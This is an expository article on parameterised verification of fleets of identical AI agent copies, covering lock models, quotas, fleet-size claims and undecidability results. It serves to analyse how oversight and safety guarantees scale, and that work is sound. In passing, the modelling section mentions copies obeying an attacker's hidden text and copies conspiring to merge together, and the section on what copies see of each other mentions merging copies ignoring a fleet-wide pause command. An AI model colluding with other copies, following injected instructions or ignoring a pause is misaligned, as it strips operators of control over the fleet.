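# Verifying AI systems made of any number of identical copies

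## What it means to verify a fleet of any size

Parameterised verification is the branch of formal verification for systems built from an unknown number of identical components. It aims to prove mathematically that a property holds for every number of components, whereas ordinary verification checks the property for one number chosen beforehand. Standard examples are voting protocols and the cache coherence protocols that keep the memories of several processors consistent. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that engineers design such protocols without regard to the number of voters or caches. The same question now arises for AI agents, because a developer can run ten or ten thousand copies of one model with the same instructions and can change the number from one hour to the next.

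### The vocabulary

A copy is one of many running AI agents started from the same model and set-up, such as one session of a coding agent working through a list of bug reports. A fleet is all the copies running at the same time, together with what they share, and n is the number of copies. Forty such sessions working on one code repository are a fleet with n = 40.

A proof requires a more exact description than a live session provides, so verification starts from a template, which formally describes one copy's states, actions and rules. In a simple template with three states, for example, a copy is idle, waiting for permission to change the repository, or editing it. The environment is everything in the model other than the copies, which here is a single lock that is either free or taken. An idle copy may start waiting at any time. A waiting copy may start editing if the lock is free, and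 takes the lock in the same step. An editing copy may stop, which frees the lock and makes the copy idle again.

The "may" in these rules leaves a choice open in the model, which computer scientists call nondeterminism, and a proof has to hold for every possible choice. Kouvaros and Lomuscio use the example of a robot that moves forward along a track with a faulty position sensor. At position 3 the sensor can read 2, 3 or 4, and the model does not specify which. The robot has to stop somewhere between positions 2 and 4, so its rule is to halt once the sensor reads 3 or more. At position 1 the highest possible reading is 2, so it never halts too early. At position 4 the lowest possible reading is 3, so it never overshoots. The argument covers every sequence of readings and requires no estimate of how often the sensor errs.

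Model checking automates this kind of argument by searching through all states of a model for a violation of a stated property. With two copies, the lock model has 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 conceivable states. A search that starts with both copies idle and the lock free reaches eight of them, none of which has both copies editing. This proves that the model satisfies the property for n = 2, but not that the real agents respect the lock.

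"Two copies never edit at once" is a safety property, a claim that something bad never happens. A liveness property is a claim that something good eventually happens, such as "every waiting copy eventually edits". The two-copy model has this safety property but not this liveness property. Its rules don't specify which copy gets a free lock, so one copy can take it repeatedly while the other waits forever.

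### Four claims that sound alike

Suppose the copies in a fleet share a quota of 1,000 requests a minute to an outside service, and each copy sends 3 a minute. The property to verify is that the fleet never exceeds its quota. A fleet of 333 copies sends 999 requests a minute, which is within the quota, but adding one more copy brings the total to 1,002. An engineer who tested every size from 1 to 300 would see every test pass, but would be wrong to conclude that the property holds at every size. Inspecting copies one at a time would not reveal the problem either, because each copy behaves the same way in the larger fleet.

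This sum is easy enough to do without tests. But in a working fleet, the number that corresponds to 3 depends on what the copies read, how often they retry and what other copies have left behind, so you can't tell from the template at what size trouble starts.

Some properties fail only in small fleets. Suppose a change enters the repository once more than half of the copies approve it, and the copy that wrote the change can vote. The property to verify is that no change enters on its author's vote alone. This fails in a fleet of one, where the author's vote is already a majority. With two or more copies, a majority requires at least two votes, so another copy must also approve.

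The two examples pull apart four statements that people easily run together when they call a multi-agent system safe:

| Claim | Quota example | Voting example |
|---|---|---|
| One copy is safe | True | False |
| Fleets up to size N passed their tests | True for N up to 333 | False, if the tests include n = 1 |
| Every fleet is safe | False | False |
| Every fleet above some size is safe | False | True, from n = 2 |

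An operator who has not yet decided how many copies to start needs the claim about every fleet size. A claim about every fleet above some size can still be useful if somebody knows that size and keeps the fleet above it. The voting rule, for example, stops protecting anything if one of two copies crashes.

Tests can miss a failure even at the fleet sizes the tester tried. In a version of the quota example where each copy sends 0, 1, 2 or 3 requests a minute, a fleet of 334 breaks the quota only if every copy sends 3, or if all but one send 3 and the last sends 2. That is 335 combinations out of 4³³⁴. If the copies chose independently, with equal odds for each number, the overrun would happen about once in 10¹⁹⁸ minutes, and a test would almost certainly never catch it. (Copies of one model may well not choose independently; if they all made the same choice each minute, the overrun would happen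 about one minute in four.) A proof treats the choices as nondeterministic and must rule out every possible overrun, however unlikely, so no proof could show that this fleet stays within its quota.

The claim about every fleet becomes true only if the design changes. Suppose the environment has a counter that lets a request through only while fewer than 1,000 have gone through in the current minute. The fleet then stays within its quota for every n, since the counter cannot pass 1,000. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* (2026) covers networks of any size with shared counters. But if each of 334 copies still sends 3 requests a minute, including retries, two requests are turned away every minute. If the rules don't specify which two, the same request can be turned away forever. The safety property therefore holds for all n, but the liveness property "every request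 eventually goes through" holds only up to n = 333. A guarantee for any number of copies is always a guarantee of a particular property.

### An infinite family of finite systems

Kouvaros and Lomuscio write 𝒯(n) for the system that consists of n copies of the template 𝒯. Each value of n gives one concrete system, so the template defines an infinite family of systems. Each member of the family is finite, and *Keeping a Crowd Safe* (2014), a survey of work on programs whose components have no individual identities, notes that an exhaustive search can therefore decide most questions about any one member. But no search can work through all the members, because the family is infinite.

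In practice the search becomes infeasible long before that. When the lock in the model is free, each of the n copies is idle or waiting, which gives 2ⁿ reachable states. When the lock is taken, one copy is editing and each of the others is idle or waiting, which adds n × 2ⁿ⁻¹. The total is the eight found above for two copies and 6,144 for ten. At 46 copies it passes 10¹⁵, and in 2013 Kouvaros and Lomuscio gave "the region of 10¹⁵ and beyond" as what the better model checkers could handle. For 30,000 copies the total has more than 9,000 digits. The count is only a rough guide to difficulty, because those tools store large sets of states compactly. However, a template with three states and one lock is also far simpler than anything an AI company runs.

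Proving a property for any number of copies is useful even though every fleet is finite and an operator could verify up to a generous ceiling. *Checking Presence Reachability Properties on Parameterized Shared-Memory Systems* (2023) describes fixing the number of processes as the intuitive approach and lists three advantages of the general proof. First, the result holds regardless of the number of processes. Second, the computation needed for the proof does not grow with the number of participants, so the method suits large systems, on which ordinary techniques scale poorly. Third, the general problem is often easier, meaning that an algorithm, or a faster one, exists for "any number" where the fixed version is hard, because a proof for any n can ignore details that depend on one particular n.

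The ceiling also depends on the operator keeping to it. A proof for up to 50,000 copies no longer applies once the operator starts 50,001, and in the quota example a single extra copy was enough to cause a failure.

A proof for every n cannot always be found. Kouvaros (2023), in *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, cites a 1986 result by Apt and Kozen that the problem is undecidable in general. Every method in the field therefore either restricts the systems it accepts or sometimes fails to give an answer.

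### From identical processes to swarms

Research continued after Apt and Kozen established their limit. In 1989 Browne, Clarke and Grumberg published "Reasoning about networks with many identical finite state processes". *Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2013) still cites it. In 1992 German and Sistla's "Reasoning about systems with many processes" gave algorithms for networks of unbounded size in which every process runs the same finite-state protocol and processes take steps together in pairs. These networks could also include a leader, a single process unlike the rest.

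Later work mostly varied how the processes communicate. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* describes papers in which processes pass a token, broadcast messages that every process receives, or compete for locks. Researchers also loosened the requirement that all components be alike. *Counting Abstraction for the Verification of Structured Parameterized Networks* (2025) covers networks that run copies of one or more process types. Its example has one controller and three workers that take and release a token. An AI deployment in which one orchestrating agent assigns tasks to many workers has much the same structure.

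In the 2010s researchers took up the question in multi-agent systems, a field that describes software and robots as agents with knowledge and goals. Kouvaros and Lomuscio put several copies of their robot on the track and wanted to express a new kind of property, that whenever a robot halts, it knows that every other robot is inside the goal region. Stating this takes a logic of knowledge as well as a logic of time, and a way to refer to "every other robot" without listing them. The thesis that came out of this work, Kouvaros (2016), *Parameterised verification for multi-agent systems*, introduced a model checker called MCMAS-P and reported experiments on cache coherence and mutual exclusion protocols, and on algorithms that robot swarms use to gather in one place or to forage. Kouvaros later wrote that the tool made it possible for the first time to verify such swarm algorithms for any number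 of robots.

### Fleet sizes in 2026

Robot swarms were a natural first application, but people have to build and pay for each robot, which keeps n modest and fairly stable. Copies of a language model aren't limited in this way. In August, by Anthropic's own count, its researchers and engineers had roughly 30,000 agents running simultaneously on the company's main internal platform (Soni, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, Reuters).

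According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI had 10,000 agents work together for a few days on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said afterwards that he had no evidence that 10,000 agents were needed, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. The company had not run the comparison because it was so expensive. Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5.5 in teams of between one and 100 agents. Operators evidently choose the number of agents, n, for each job according to budget and deadline, and a guarantee for any n is meant for this situation.

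The numbers are likely to grow. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) estimate that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. They count each continuously running session of a model as an agent, which is close to the sense of "copy" used here. Their estimate covers the whole industry, with its many operators and templates, so it does not describe any one fleet.

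Anthropic's 30,000 agents may not be a single fleet in the strict sense either, since the company's figure does not show how many of them run from the same set-up. They do share part of their environment. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that every action of these agents passes through an online monitor before execution. "No action runs before the monitor has screened it" is a safety property of the kind defined above, and it must hold for however many agents the company starts next month. But Anthropic presented it as a measurement for August, which is evidence about the fleets that ran that month.

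## Modelling one copy, its environment and what copies can see of each other

A guarantee for every fleet size is proved about a model, so it applies to the real system only as far as the model is accurate. The modeller decides what states a copy can be in, whether copies act in turn or all at once, what they learn about one another, and whether they can join or leave. Any of these decisions can determine whether a property holds.

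### The template and the merge lock

*Formal Verification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2019) defines an agent as a tuple ⟨L, ι, Act, P, t⟩. L is the set of local states, ι is the state in which every copy starts, and Act is the set of actions. The protocol P gives the actions a copy may perform in each local state, and the transition function t gives the next local state. The environment has a tuple of the same form. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's 2013 template also has a labelling function, which attaches facts such as "has halted" to local states so that a property can refer to those facts.

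Take a fleet of coding agents that work on separate branches of a repository and merge their finished work into the main branch. Two merges at once could corrupt the main branch, so the agents share a merge lock. Each copy is working, waiting or merging, and starts out working. The lock is free or taken, and starts out free. Three actions change something:

| Action | Copy before | Lock before | Copy after | Lock after |
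|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | working | either | waiting | unchanged |
| take | waiting | free | merging | taken |
| release | merging | taken | working | free |

A copy may also do nothing in any state. Asking involves only the copy that asks. Taking and releasing the lock are joint steps of one copy and the lock, so a copy tests the lock and takes it in a single step. This is the lock model described earlier with its states renamed, and with two copies it has the same eight reachable states. The property to verify is that two copies never merge at the same time. It holds for every n because a copy can start merging only when the lock is free, and the lock stays taken until that copy stops merging.

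"Working" stands for hours of reading files, writing code and running tests. The template leaves out these details because they don't affect the lock. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey from 2026, describes richer models, whose states include the agent's memory, its history of tool calls and facts such as whether it has exceeded its budget. Each yes-or-no fact can double the number of local states. With one such fact, the merge-lock template would have six local states, and two copies would have 6 × 6 × 2 = 72 conceivable states instead of 18. Keeping only the distinctions that the property or the rules mention therefore limits the number of states to check.

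### Where the language model comes in

A language model's next action depends on its weights, often billions of numbers, and on all the text it is working from. A template that included these would be too large to search, so the template leaves them out. The protocol P lists the actions a copy could take in each local state and leaves the language model's choice among them nondeterministic. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* calls a language model in this role a "non-deterministic oracle", meaning a source of answers whose inner workings play no part in the proof. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) similarly treats each call to a language model as an opaque function. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) writes a decision as an either/or, and the checker explores both branches even if the language model would almost always choose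 one of them.

The resulting proof does not depend on the language model's training or prompt, so it still holds after a switch to a newer model. It covers copies that follow their instructions, misunderstand them, or obey an attacker's text hidden in a file. It also covers coordinated action, because the formal model includes every combination of choices by all the copies, even those in which every copy makes the same mistake in the same minute or follows a plan agreed in secret. For example, if ten copies conspire to merge at once, the lock still admits only one.

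All of this requires P to list everything a copy can do. A permission setting shortens the list, but an instruction to use the lock does not, because a language model can disregard instructions. If a copy holds credentials that let it push directly to the main branch, the protocol for "working" has to include that push, and the property fails as soon as there are two copies.

Such broad coverage causes false alarms, which are violations that occur in the formal model but never in the real system. Suppose the lock is a file that any copy can delete. The protocol must then allow deletion in every local state, and a model checker will report a violation in which one copy is merging when a waiting copy deletes the lock file, creates its own and merges too. Perhaps the language model would never do this, but the checker cannot rule it out because the formal model contains no likelihoods.

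An engineer can respond by moving the lock to a server that accepts a release only from the copy that is merging. This removes the alarm and keeps the proof independent of the language model. An easier option is to remove deletion from the protocol on the grounds that nobody has seen an agent do it. But the proof then depends on an observation about past behaviour, and anyone who cites the guarantee should cite that assumption too.

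Liveness properties produce false alarms even more readily. In this model, a merging copy may do nothing forever, so the property "every waiting copy eventually merges" fails, although real merges finish within minutes. The usual remedy is a fairness assumption, for example that a copy which can always take its next step eventually takes it. This removes the false alarm but not the real problem that other copies can keep getting the lock while one waits.

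The alternative is to keep the neural network in the template. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) does this for agents that perceive through a network and choose actions by ordinary rules. Its example is a colony that needs guarding. In the two-agent version, each agent starts with a health of 2. Guarding lowers an agent's health by 1, and resting restores 1 if another agent guards. If no agent guards, every agent loses 2, so both die immediately if both rest. The network determines whether an agent volunteers to guard, can only rest, or has died.

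This kind of proof is based on what the network does, so it avoids the false alarms that come from treating the network's behaviour as arbitrary. But the proof applies to only one set of weights, so it no longer holds if the network is retrained, and the method handles only properties that cover a fixed number of future steps. A network that sorts situations into three kinds is also far simpler than a language model.

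### In turn or all together

In an interleaved model, one copy acts at a time, alone or jointly with the environment, and the copies can act in any order. In a synchronous model, every copy chooses an action in every round, and all the actions take effect together. Some models mix the two. In Kouvaros and Lomuscio's 2013 framework, each action belongs either to a single agent or to all agents at once.

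Interleaving suits coding agents because they run at their own speeds. The model lets one copy take a thousand steps while another takes none, so the proof covers every ratio of speeds. It also puts simultaneous events in sequence, which usually makes it no less accurate. If two copies edit separate branches at the same instant, either order gives the same result, and a lock server that receives two requests at once has to handle one of them first. A synchronous model suits a fleet that works in rounds, such as one whose orchestrator waits for every answer to a batch of tasks before sending the next batch.

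Whether a property holds can depend on this modelling choice. In *SMT-based Safety Verification of Parameterised Multi-Agent Systems*, Felli, Gianola and Montali (2020) describe robots that attack a position through one of two waypoints, A or B. A cannon defends the position and can block one waypoint with a pulse while firing blasts at the other. It blocks A and fires at B whenever robots arrive there.

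In Felli and colleagues' concurrent version, every robot at B has to take part in the blast step, so the blast destroys them all and the defence works. In their interleaved version, at least one robot takes part in the step and the others can skip it, so if two robots move to B together, one can get through. The templates are identical in both versions. A command that stops a whole fleet raises the same issue. If the model makes every copy obey in a single step, the proof assumes that no copy lags behind, and somebody has to check that the real command works that way.

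### A lock that fails with two copies

Whatever the model puts into a single step happens without interruption. The merge lock is safe because testing and taking are one step, and a small change to the implementation removes this protection. Suppose a copy first reads a lock file to see whether the lock is free and then, as a separate action, writes "taken" into it. The template needs a fourth local state, "cleared", for a copy that has seen a free lock and has not yet taken it:

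| Action | Copy before | Lock before | Copy after | Lock after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ask | working | either | waiting | unchanged |
| check | waiting | free | cleared | unchanged |
| take | cleared | either | merging | taken |
| release | merging | either | working | free |

With a single copy, no collision is possible, and the lock is recorded as taken exactly while the copy merges. With two copies, the property fails in six steps. Both copies ask, both check the lock and find it free before either has taken it, and then both take it and merge. A search of the two-copy model reaches 22 of its 32 states, and in one of them both copies are merging.

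In a larger fleet, any number of copies can pass the check while the lock is free, so all n can end up merging at once. One collision can also lead to another, because the first copy to finish marks the lock free while the other is still merging. A third copy can then check the lock correctly and start merging too.

Tests may never reveal this, because the gap between checking and taking could last only a few milliseconds. Xia and colleagues warn that coordination bugs stay hidden because they depend on such rare schedules. An exhaustive search of the interleaved model will find the bad order, but only if the model keeps checking and taking as separate steps, as the program does. If the modeller uses the one-step "take" instead, the search will wrongly show that the faulty program is safe.

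### What one copy learns about the others

The copies in the merge-lock model communicate only through the lock, which is a shared variable. *Keeping a Crowd Safe* compares four means of communication by asking who receives what a process sends, and whether a crowd of identical processes can single out one of its members. The answers, from the most powerful means to the least, are as follows:

| Means of communication | Who receives what a copy sends | Can identical copies single one out? |
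|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | Every other copy | Yes |
| Shared store with a lock | At least one copy | Yes |
| Pairwise meeting | One other copy | No |
| Shared store without a lock | Possibly nobody | No |

The merge lock is meant to single out one copy. A single broadcast message can do this, because the sender moves to one state and every other copy has to react by moving to another. In a pairwise meeting, two copies change state together, one as sender and one as receiver. Pairwise meetings can't guarantee a single winner in a large enough fleet, because whenever one copy makes a move, others in the same state can make the same move right after it.

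The faulty merge lock belongs in the bottom row of the table, so careful programming will not repair it. When copies have no individual identities and can only read and write a store of fixed size in separate steps, no template can guarantee a single winner for every n, so the environment has to change. *Safety Analysis of Parameterized Networks with Shared Counters* shows that one shared counter is enough. If the counter starts at 1 and processes can subtract from it only while it is above 0, the first process to subtract is isolated from the others. The sound merge lock is a counter of this kind. If every counter starts at 0, no process can be isolated in this way.

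Passing a token is a restricted kind of pairwise meeting, in which one copy gives the token and another takes it. If there is only one token and only its holder may merge, two copies can never merge at once. However, if the holder stops responding, no other copy can merge.

Pairwise meetings and broadcasts both idealise how agents exchange messages. The sender in a pairwise meeting must wait until another agent is ready to receive. *Wait-Only Broadcast Protocols are Easier to Verify* (2025) describes a non-blocking variant in which the sender can go ahead without a receiver, which is closer to what happens when an agent messages a crashed session.

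Messages between language models also have no fixed format. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that what a receiver gets is usually, but not always, close to the agreed form. A template with a finite list of messages therefore needs an entry for unintelligible messages and a rule for what a copy may do after receiving one.

Some models let a step depend directly on the states of the other copies. Jaber, Jacobs and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards*, use the example of smoke detectors that should send at most two reports to the fire department. Suppose two of five detectors have noticed smoke and one of them broadcasts it. In the same step, the two that noticed smoke become candidates and the other three become idle. A later step moves up to two candidates into the reporting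 state, only if every detector is idle or a candidate.

If a rule could check the state of every other copy, the merge lock would be unnecessary, because the rule could be "start merging if every other copy is working or waiting". The proof would be easy, but it would assume that a copy can inspect the whole fleet and act on the result before anything changes. Jaber and colleagues justify their powerful steps by assuming that each one stands for an agreement protocol that somebody has verified separately. Without such a protocol, the rule describes the faulty lock, in which other copies can change state between a copy's check and its action.

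In synchronous models, a copy often learns which actions occurred in a round, but not who took them or how many copies did. This is enough for the colony, because a resting agent only needs to know whether any agent guarded. A lock requires slightly more information. Kouvaros and colleagues define a class of "collective" open systems in which a copy is unaffected by whether another copy took the same action, and they point out that mutual exclusion does not fit this class. If two waiting copies take the lock in the same round, each ends up in the state it would have reached alone, so both are merging. Their model of a railway tunnel avoids this by letting each train know what the others did. A train may begin to enter only if all the others wait in that round, so two trains that approach together both stay outside.

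Kouvaros and colleagues note that a model can also show how many copies took an action, up to some fixed number. That is enough for a rule such as "hold back if five others are already sending requests". It is not enough for the majority vote described earlier, because five approvals are a majority in a fleet of eight but not in a fleet of eighty. Threshold automata, a model for protocols that must survive failures, can compare a count with a parameter such as the number of failed processes, but their counters can only go up.

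These details affect what happens when a fleet-wide command such as "pause" is issued. In the 2013 framework of Kouvaros and Lomuscio, an action shared by all agents can happen only when every agent's protocol allows it. If an engineer models "pause" this way and merging copies do not accept it, a single merging copy prevents the whole fleet from pausing. In a broadcast model, the template must define a reaction to every message in every state, so no copy can block the command. But that reaction may be to carry on as before, in which case the merging copy ignores the pause.

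### Copies that join and leave

Most parameterised models allow any number of copies n but keep n fixed for the whole run, while operators of AI agents start and stop copies all the time. *Finite Abstractions for the Verification of Epistemic Properties in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Belardinelli, Grossi and Lomuscio, 2015) gave an early formal treatment of systems whose agents may join or leave during a run.

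Kouvaros and colleagues later reduced the problem to the fixed case for the two classes of open system they studied. They did this by adding two local states to the template, one for a copy that has not joined yet and one for a copy that has left. Every copy starts in the not-yet-joined state, may join at any time, and may leave from any ordinary state. A copy that has left cannot return, so a restarted session counts as a new copy. The property holds in the open system if and only if it holds for every n in the fixed system with the enlarged template.

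When copies can join and leave, n counts every copy that ever joins, so a service that runs 10,000 sessions in a day, with never more than 40 at once, has n = 10,000. A guarantee for all n still covers this case, but one that holds only from some minimum fleet size does not carry over, because all but one of the copies may be absent at any moment. For example, the voting rule that was safe for n ≥ 2 is unsafe again once copies can leave.

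Departures also affect the lock. Kouvaros and colleagues checked their tunnel with a controller that shows a red light while a train is inside. They confirmed that two trains are never in the tunnel together, however many trains join and leave. The property "a red light eventually turns green" failed, because a train that leaves the system while inside the tunnel keeps the light red forever. The merge lock has the same defect. If a copy crashes while merging, the lock stays taken and no other copy can merge. A time limit on the lock would fix this, but if the copy was only slow, a second copy could start merging beside it. The fix is safe only if the environment confirms that the copy has gone before freeing the lock.

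The method also assumes that only finitely many copies join in any one run. This cannot hide a safety violation, which occurs after finitely many steps and therefore finitely many arrivals, but it can hide a liveness failure. Suppose a service starts a new session for every bug report, and each session merges once and leaves. If arrivals eventually stop, a waiting copy gets its turn as long as every copy keeps taking steps. If they never stop, newcomers can overtake it forever, but the method does not consider such runs.

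## Stating the guarantee and finding out whether it can be decided

After building the model, an engineer has to state the property to prove in a form that makes sense for every fleet size. Whether any algorithm can always decide if the property holds at every size depends on the kind of property and how the copies communicate.

### Properties that do not mention n

To check that two copies never merge at the same time, a model checker needs a formula about particular copies. With three copies, the formula has to rule out simultaneous merges for three pairs. With 30,000 copies, it would have to do so for about 450 million pairs, and each fleet size would need its own formula.

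Indexed properties avoid this by using variables that stand for copies. The merge-lock property becomes "for every two different copies i and j, i and j are never merging at the same time", which applies to a fleet of any size. Kouvaros and Lomuscio write their property of the robots on the track as ⋀{i,j} AG(hᵢ → Kᵢgⱼ). Here ⋀{i,j} means "for every two different robots i and j", AG means "at every point of every run", and hᵢ → Kᵢgⱼ means that if robot i has halted, it knows that robot j is in the goal region.

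"At most five copies send requests at once" takes six variables to express, as "for every six different copies, at least one is not sending". No fixed number of variables can express "more than half of the copies approve", because the number of copies involved grows with n.

A checker only has to check one pair of copies, because the copies are interchangeable. Suppose copies 7 and 12 merge at the same time in some run. If we swap the names 7 and 1 throughout that run, and also 12 and 2, then copies 1 and 2 merge at the same time in the renamed run. The renamed run is also a run of the model, because all copies start in the same state and follow the same template, and the lock treats them alike. So if copies 1 and 2 can never merge at the same time, no two copies can.

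Symmetry reduction lets us check a property with m variables on copies 1 to m alone, and the result holds for every choice of m copies. The other copies must stay in the model because they can still affect what copies 1 to m do, so the proof must still cover every number of copies n.

The argument fails if anything in the model treats copies differently by name. If the lock always goes to the waiting copy with the lowest session number, copies 1 and 2 have an advantage over 7 and 12, so we learn little about the rest by checking them. In a ring, renaming has to preserve which copies are neighbours, so neighbours and more distant pairs need separate checks. Fleets with several templates cause less trouble. German and Sistla note in *Reasoning about Systems with Many Processes* that their method for identical processes also works for a fixed number of classes. In a fleet of writers and reviewers,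 a property of two copies needs three checks: two writers, two reviewers, and one of each.

### Logics without "next"

Standard temporal logics have an operator "next", which refers to the state exactly one step later. Logics for fleets usually leave it out because, as Kouvaros and Lomuscio explain, it can be used to count the copies. Suppose two or more copies form a ring and do nothing but pass a single token to their neighbour, once per step. The formula "a copy that holds the token holds it again exactly five steps later" is true in a ring of five and false in every other, so its truth depends on n even though n does not appear in it. By contrast, "a copy that holds the token eventually holds it again" is true in every ring.

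Adding copies to an interleaved model also adds steps in which a given copy does nothing. A formula without "next" has the same truth value whether a state lasts one step or a hundred, so these extra steps don't affect it.

These logics cannot express "every copy stops within three steps of the alarm". This is a small loss in an interleaved model, where a step has no fixed duration. Counting steps is more meaningful in a synchronous model, such as the colony of neural agents, where each step is a round. The logics can still express "after the alarm, no copy merges until a person clears it", which needs only the operator "until".

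### What copies know and what they can bring about

In these logics, a copy "knows" a fact if the fact is true in every reachable state of the fleet in which that copy has its current local state. This is a technical definition and doesn't imply anything about a language model's beliefs.

In the sound merge lock, a merging copy knows that no other copy is merging, whatever the fleet size. In the faulty lock, a copy in the state "cleared" has checked the lock but not yet taken it. In a fleet of one, the lock is always free at that point, so the copy knows that it is free. In a fleet of two, the copy does not know this, because the other copy may have taken the lock since the check. The template and the copy's local state are the same in both cases, so the copy loses this knowledge only because the fleet is larger.

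Other logics describe what agents can bring about, for example whether two copies could agree on a plan that forces two merges to overlap. *Computationally Feasible Strategies* (2023) studies whether a group of agents has one strategy that works in every member of a family of models, when the strategy may use only limited computing time. The limit suits AI agents, whose plans also take computation, but the question is undecidable even for a single agent and a safety property.

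### Why no general method exists

Apt and Kozen set the field's basic limit in a three-page paper, as Apt recalled in *Two three pages papers* (2012). The limit rests on the halting problem. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program eventually stops. A fleet of fixed size has a fixed amount of memory, so it cannot run every program to the end. But a larger fleet has more memory, and there is no upper limit on fleet size.

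*Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals* (2012) outlines a version of the argument in which the copies serve as counters. Two counters, A and B, are enough to carry out any computation, if a program can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, and test whether it is 0. One copy acts as the controller, and its local state records which line of the program comes next. It can get this role by sending a broadcast that puts every other copy in reserve. The value of A is then the number of copies in the local state "A", and the same goes for B:

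| Instruction | What happens in the fleet |
|---|---|
| Add 1 to A | The controller moves one copy from reserve to A |
| Subtract 1 from A | The controller moves one copy from A to reserve |
| If A is 0, jump to another line | The controller jumps, which the rules allow only if no copy is in A |

Suppose a program adds 1 to A twice, subtracts 1 until A is 0, and then halts. A fleet of two has only one copy in reserve, so it gets stuck at the second addition. A fleet of three completes the program. The property "no copy ever reaches the halt state" therefore holds for n = 1 and n = 2 but fails for all n ≥ 3.

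The same translation works for any program, which gives the proof:

1. Take any program and build its template as above. This is a routine translation that a computer can do.
2. If the program halts after k steps, it has added 1 at most k times, so a controller and k other copies are enough to run it. The property fails for n = k + 1.
3. If the program never halts, every fleet either runs forever or gets stuck for lack of copies. None reaches the halt state, so the property holds for every n.
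4. An algorithm that could decide the property for every template would therefore decide whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible.

Researchers still use this construction. The version in *Parameterized Verification of Asynchronous Round-Based Distributed Algorithms via Reduction to Finite-Counter Systems* (2026) has a controller, two groups of copies that serve as counters, and a reserve. It carries out one instruction per round.

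Copies can also store a Turing machine's tape directly, with one cell in each copy. Even very limited communication between copies can make the problem undecidable. Jaber and colleagues cite a proof of this for finite-state processes that pass a token with two possible values around a ring.

The guarantee is hard to decide because it must hold for every n. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) shows that this difficulty arises even when n limits the number of steps instead of counting copies. Each system in its family runs the same program for at most n steps, so running the system is enough to decide a single case, but deciding all the cases together is again the halting problem. The proof in *Computationally Feasible Strategies* is similar. Its one agent can only stay idle while a Turing machine runs, so it can keep the machine from accepting only if the machine would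 never accept anyway.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out any single algorithm that always stops with the right answer for every template and property. Such an algorithm would also answer hard questions in mathematics. For example, a short program can go through the even numbers from 4 upwards and halt at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. The template that encodes this program satisfies "no copy ever reaches the halt state" for every n if and only if Goldbach's conjecture of 1742 is true.

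Particular templates can still have simple proofs. For example, the theorem doesn't affect the one-sentence argument that the merge lock works for every n.

An engineer can look for failures by checking n = 1, then n = 2, and so on. Each check finishes in principle, so the search eventually finds a failure if the property fails at any size. If the property holds at every size, the search never ends, so it can't confirm that there are no failures. No formula can compute from the template and the property how far the search has to go, because searching up to that size would then decide the question, which no algorithm can do in general.

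German and Sistla show how a proof can succeed in a class that has no general method. In their example, processes in a ring pass a token, and only the holder may enter a critical section, the part of the program that two processes must not run at once. They drop the ring and let the holder give the token to any process. Every run of the ring is also a run of this looser model. They use their algorithm to prove that two processes are never in the critical section together there, so the same is true in rings of every size. The method is sound but incomplete, because a violation in the looser model may be one that can't occur in any ring. It also doesn't carry over directly to liveness, since a run that is fair in the ring may be unfair in the looser model.

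The limit also applies to generating the template automatically from the property. *Parameterized Synthesis* (2014) uses the halting problem to show that no algorithm can always determine whether a suitable program exists, even for two identical processes that communicate by passing a token.

### When an extra copy changes nothing

The counter construction depends on the zero test. A controller that meets copies one at a time can confirm that some copy is in A by meeting one, but it cannot confirm that A is empty. Without the rule that permits the jump only when A is empty, the controller could jump while copies remain in A and reach the halt state of a program that never halts.

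German and Sistla get around this by putting the zero test into the property. Their controller may jump at any time, but the formula covers only runs in which no copy is in A whenever the controller goes directly from the line before the jump to the line after it. The formula uses "next" to express "directly". With "next" and variables for copies, the problem is undecidable even though the copies communicate only in pairs. *Counter Attack on Byzantine Generals* proves undecidability even for processes that do not communicate at all, where all the coordination has to come from the property.

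Models without a zero test are often monotonic, which means that adding a copy never blocks a step that was possible before. In the faulty merge lock, two copies collide after six steps. If a third copy is added and stays in the state "working" throughout, the same six steps are still possible and the same two copies collide. The same is true for any number of extra copies, so the lock fails for every n from 2 upwards.

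In a monotone model, a violation such as "at least two copies are merging" therefore persists in all larger fleets. The property either holds for every n or fails at every size from some number upwards. If a complete check of a fleet of 40 finds no violation, no smaller fleet has one either, but a fleet of 41 still might. Monotonicity also allows a search that covers all sizes at once and always terminates.

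Broadcast models are also monotone. An extra copy has to react to each message, which may move it to another state, but it can't stop the sender from sending or change how the other copies react.

A rule such as "proceed only if no other copy is active" breaks monotonicity. Suppose a copy may rebuild a shared index only under this rule, and each copy counts as active from start to finish. Then only a fleet of one can rebuild the index. If a bug in the rebuild corrupts the index, the property "no copy corrupts the index" fails for n = 1 but holds for every larger n.

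The pattern of failures can also be much less regular. Suppose a controller takes copies out of reserve one by one, starting in state "even" and switching between "even" and "odd" each time. If the reserve is empty while the controller is in "even", the controller does something forbidden. Counting the controller as one of the copies, fleets of 1, 3, 5 and so on fail, while fleets of 2, 4, 6 and so on are safe. An engineer who tests fleets of 10, 100 and 1,000 will see every test pass. A rule like "proceed only if no other copy is active" removes the assurance that a failure at one size will recur at all larger sizes, even though the rule looks cautious to an operator.

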